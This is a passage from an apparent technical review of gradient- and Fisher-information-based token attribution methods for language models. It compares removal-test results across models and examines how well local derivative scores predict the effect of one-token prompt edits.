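The main test covered six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters and 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. LAMBADA contains stories whose last word is predictable only from the wider context, and IWSLT2017 contains German text with English translations. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues set the embeddings of the highest-ranked 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct last word fell. They combined the three results into one number, which is more negative when the ranking finds more influential tokens. The baselines were gradient times input and integrated gradients.

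In the table, "distribution-level" means the better of Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope.

| Model | LAMBADA, best baseline | LAMBADA, distribution-level | IWSLT2017, best baseline | IWSLT2017, distribution-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −1.28 | −1.32 | −1.04 | −1.09 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −1.12 | −1.17 | −0.77 | −0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | −1.72 | −1.86 | −1.36 | −1.38 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −1.39 | −1.55 | −1.12 | −1.20 |
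| Gemma-3 1B | −1.56 | −1.67 | −1.36 | −1.39 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −1.70 | −1.81 | −1.34 | −1.20 |

The distribution-level scores were significantly better in 10 of the 12 settings. For translation, the difference was inconclusive with Qwen2.5 1.5B, and integrated gradients did better with Gemma-3 4B. Many of the improvements were small. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the two gradient methods scored −1.32 and −1.28, while removing random tokens scored −0.26, so using any gradient method made far more difference than choosing the best one.

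Comparing Fisher Scope with Semantic Scope is a cleaner test of whether using the whole distribution helps, because the two differ only in the direction v. Fisher Scope did better in all 12 settings, by 0.01 to 0.14. This is surprising because the evaluation concerns the correct word, which Semantic Scope uses and Fisher Scope does not. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues suggest that the tokens that move the whole distribution are also the ones its likely predictions depend on most.

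Fisher Scope's gain may have another explanation. The test measures a log-probability, but Semantic Scope and both baselines differentiate the correct word's raw score, which changes when all scores shift together. Fisher Scope ignores such shifts, as does the gradient of the log-probability, but the study did not include that gradient. It is therefore unclear whether the gain comes from using the whole distribution or only from removing the shift.

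The results also depend on how a token is removed. When the researchers inserted a padding token instead of zeros, a Jacobian Scope was best or tied for best in all 12 settings, including the one where integrated gradients had done best. Integrated gradients started from embeddings of zero, the same values that the main test inserted, which may have helped it in that setting. In most other settings, this baseline probably hurt it. When all embeddings are close to zero, the input is far from any real text, and the model's largest gradients fall on the earliest tokens regardless of their meaning. These gradients then dominate the average along the path.

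The KL method (Paananen, Piironen and colleagues, 2019) and R-sens (Paananen and colleagues, 2021) scored predictors by their effect on the whole predictive distribution. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues' later claim that Fisher Scope and Temperature Scope are, to their knowledge, the first methods to attribute the full distribution is therefore too broad. The two earlier methods also included uncertainty about the parameters, which Jacobian Scopes leaves out.

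*Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models* (Liu, Du et al., 2024) had already used the trace of the Fisher information with respect to the input embeddings to measure how easily added context changes a model's answer. The newer work adds a separate score for each token, which takes only one backward pass, and the removal tests.

### Predicting the effect of a one-token edit

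Removal tests check whether a ranking finds important tokens. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) asked the harder question of whether the Fisher form can predict how much a particular edit will change the output. They wrote customer messages to a fictional bank, chose 200, and made 50 versions of each by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. They measured the symmetric KL divergence between the distributions for the first token of the reply. The models were Qwen3-0.6B, which is trained to follow instructions, and the older GPT-2-small, which is not.

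For two prompts whose embeddings differ by δ, the Fisher score at one prompt is √(δᵀGδ), where G is the Fisher matrix for all the embeddings of the message at that prompt. Unlike Jacobian Scopes, this score uses the direction of the actual edit. Cavanagh and colleagues also averaged the scores at the two prompts and, separately, integrated the score along the straight line between them, using six points. The table shows each score's average rank correlation with the actual change in output. "All pairs" includes comparisons between two edited versions of the same message.

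| Score | Qwen3, all pairs | Qwen3, original to edit | GPT-2, all pairs | GPT-2, original to edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance between embeddings | 0.21 | 0.214 | 0.15 | 0.064 |
| Fisher score at one prompt (the original, in the original-to-edit columns) | 0.40 | 0.218 | 0.40 | 0.354 |
| Fisher score averaged over both prompts | 0.56 | 0.635 | 0.50 | 0.474 |
| Fisher score along the path | 0.84 | 0.899 | 0.91 | 0.940 |

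Someone who wants to predict the effect of an edit without running it has only the original message. On Qwen3, the Fisher score computed from that message was barely better than Euclidean distance, at 0.218 compared with 0.214. Of the five edits it ranked highest for each message, an average of 0.77 were among the five most disruptive, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. On GPT-2, the average was 1.39. The correlation of 0.40 across all pairs is a poor guide to how useful the score is for this prediction on Qwen3, because 1,225 of the 1,275 pairs for each message compare two edited versions.

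The Fisher score at the edited message was much more informative on Qwen3, with a correlation of 0.608. So the local derivatives contain information about the edit, but much of it is available only at the edited message.

One of the bank messages was "someone stole my card can you shut it down". Replacing "you" with "Vous" made Qwen3 reply entirely in French, the largest change that any of the 50 edits caused. The Fisher score at the original message ranked this edit 26th, Euclidean distance ranked it 32nd, and the path score ranked it 2nd. More generally, the Fisher score at the original message underestimated the effect of edits to function words such as pronouns and prepositions, which were the most disruptive kind.

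### Why the local score fails for finite edits

In the two-class classifier, the derivative is correct but poorly predicts the effect of a unit step. At (1, 1), the first class has a probability of 0.95. Lowering x1 by 1 reduces this probability to 0.5, a KL divergence of 0.50, while raising x1 by 1 increases it to 0.998, a divergence of only 0.10. The local Fisher form predicts a divergence of 0.20 for both steps because it always gives the same value for a step and its reverse. Integrating the Fisher score along each step gives lengths of 1.13 for the decrease and 0.34 for the increase, which correctly ranks the decrease as the larger change.

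In the language models, the Fisher score also changed along the path, and near the middle it was typically about 1.6 times its value at the ends on Qwen3 and about four times on GPT-2. The embeddings near the middle don't belong to any token, and the models are unusually sensitive to them. With 11 points instead of six, the correlation on a subset of 40 Qwen3 messages rose from 0.83 to 0.87.

The path score's success is less impressive than the correlation suggests. Adding up the signed changes in the token scores along the whole path would give the actual change exactly, by the same theorem that makes integrated gradients complete. The Fisher length discards the signs, so it also counts movements of the distribution that later reverse, but it should still follow the actual change closely. The path score also saves no computation, since it takes six passes with derivatives for each edit,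 while running the edited prompt takes one ordinary pass and gives the exact answer. Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge this and present the path score as a test of the geometry.

Cavanagh and colleagues also computed a score from the Euclidean change in the vector of probabilities. On Qwen3, its correlations for all pairs were 0.37 at one prompt and 0.81 along the path, compared with 0.40 and 0.84 for the Fisher score. Most of the Fisher score's advantage over the distance between embeddings therefore comes from differentiating the model's output, and only a little comes from using the Fisher metric.

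Other work on language models confirms that the accuracy of local estimates varies widely. Liu, Du and colleagues compared the trace with a direct estimate, which samples up to 256 contexts to measure how much adding them changes the answer. The trace was about 70 times as fast to compute, and across 14 models its rank correlation with the direct estimate ranged from 0.37 to 0.78 for open questions and from 0.18 to 0.47 for yes-or-no questions. The trace is a local estimate, but adding a sentence of context is a large change. The trace also assumes that all directions of change are equally likely, which the researchers concede has no theoretical basis.

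Similar errors occur when researchers study a model's internal components. The direct method, activation patching, replaces one component's activity with its value from another prompt and reruns the model. Attribution patching estimates the effects for all components from one backward pass. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.09 between the two methods' results in one robot-control model. For one type of change, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the actual effect was negative.

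Errors in attribution patching can be concentrated in a few components. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components of GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error, so measuring a few effects directly can remove much of it. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) flags unreliable estimates and corrects them with second derivatives.

Second derivatives help predict the effect of a finite change only if the curvature at the starting point resembles the curvature over the whole change. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) motivates a Hessian-based score with the function log(1 + exp(u)), whose slope is almost zero when u is very negative. But its second derivative is almost zero there too. At u = −10 both are about 0.00005, so a second-order approximation gives an increase of about 0.004 when u is raised to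 2, while the actual increase is 2.1. HETA also masks each token and measures the resulting KL divergence, which captures the effect of a finite change. The paper's main comparison is hard to interpret because it reports scores of up to 5.1 for HETA on a measure that, as defined, cannot exceed 1.

These failures are compatible with the good results in the removal tests. To do well in those tests, a method only has to rank the influential tokens near the top, and the tokens of a long passage probably differ greatly in influence. In *Prompt Geometry*, the method had to rank edits of nearly the same size. Local derivatives seem adequate for finding the words that matter in a prompt, but not for predicting which replacement will change the reply most.

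For that purpose, running the edited prompts is better. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) does this without derivatives, by replacing a token with its nearest neighbours, sampling replies and testing whether their distribution has changed. A local Fisher score could save computation only if the analyst calculated the matrix G once for the original message and used it to screen very many candidate edits. On Qwen3, this would have worked hardly better than screening by Euclidean distance.
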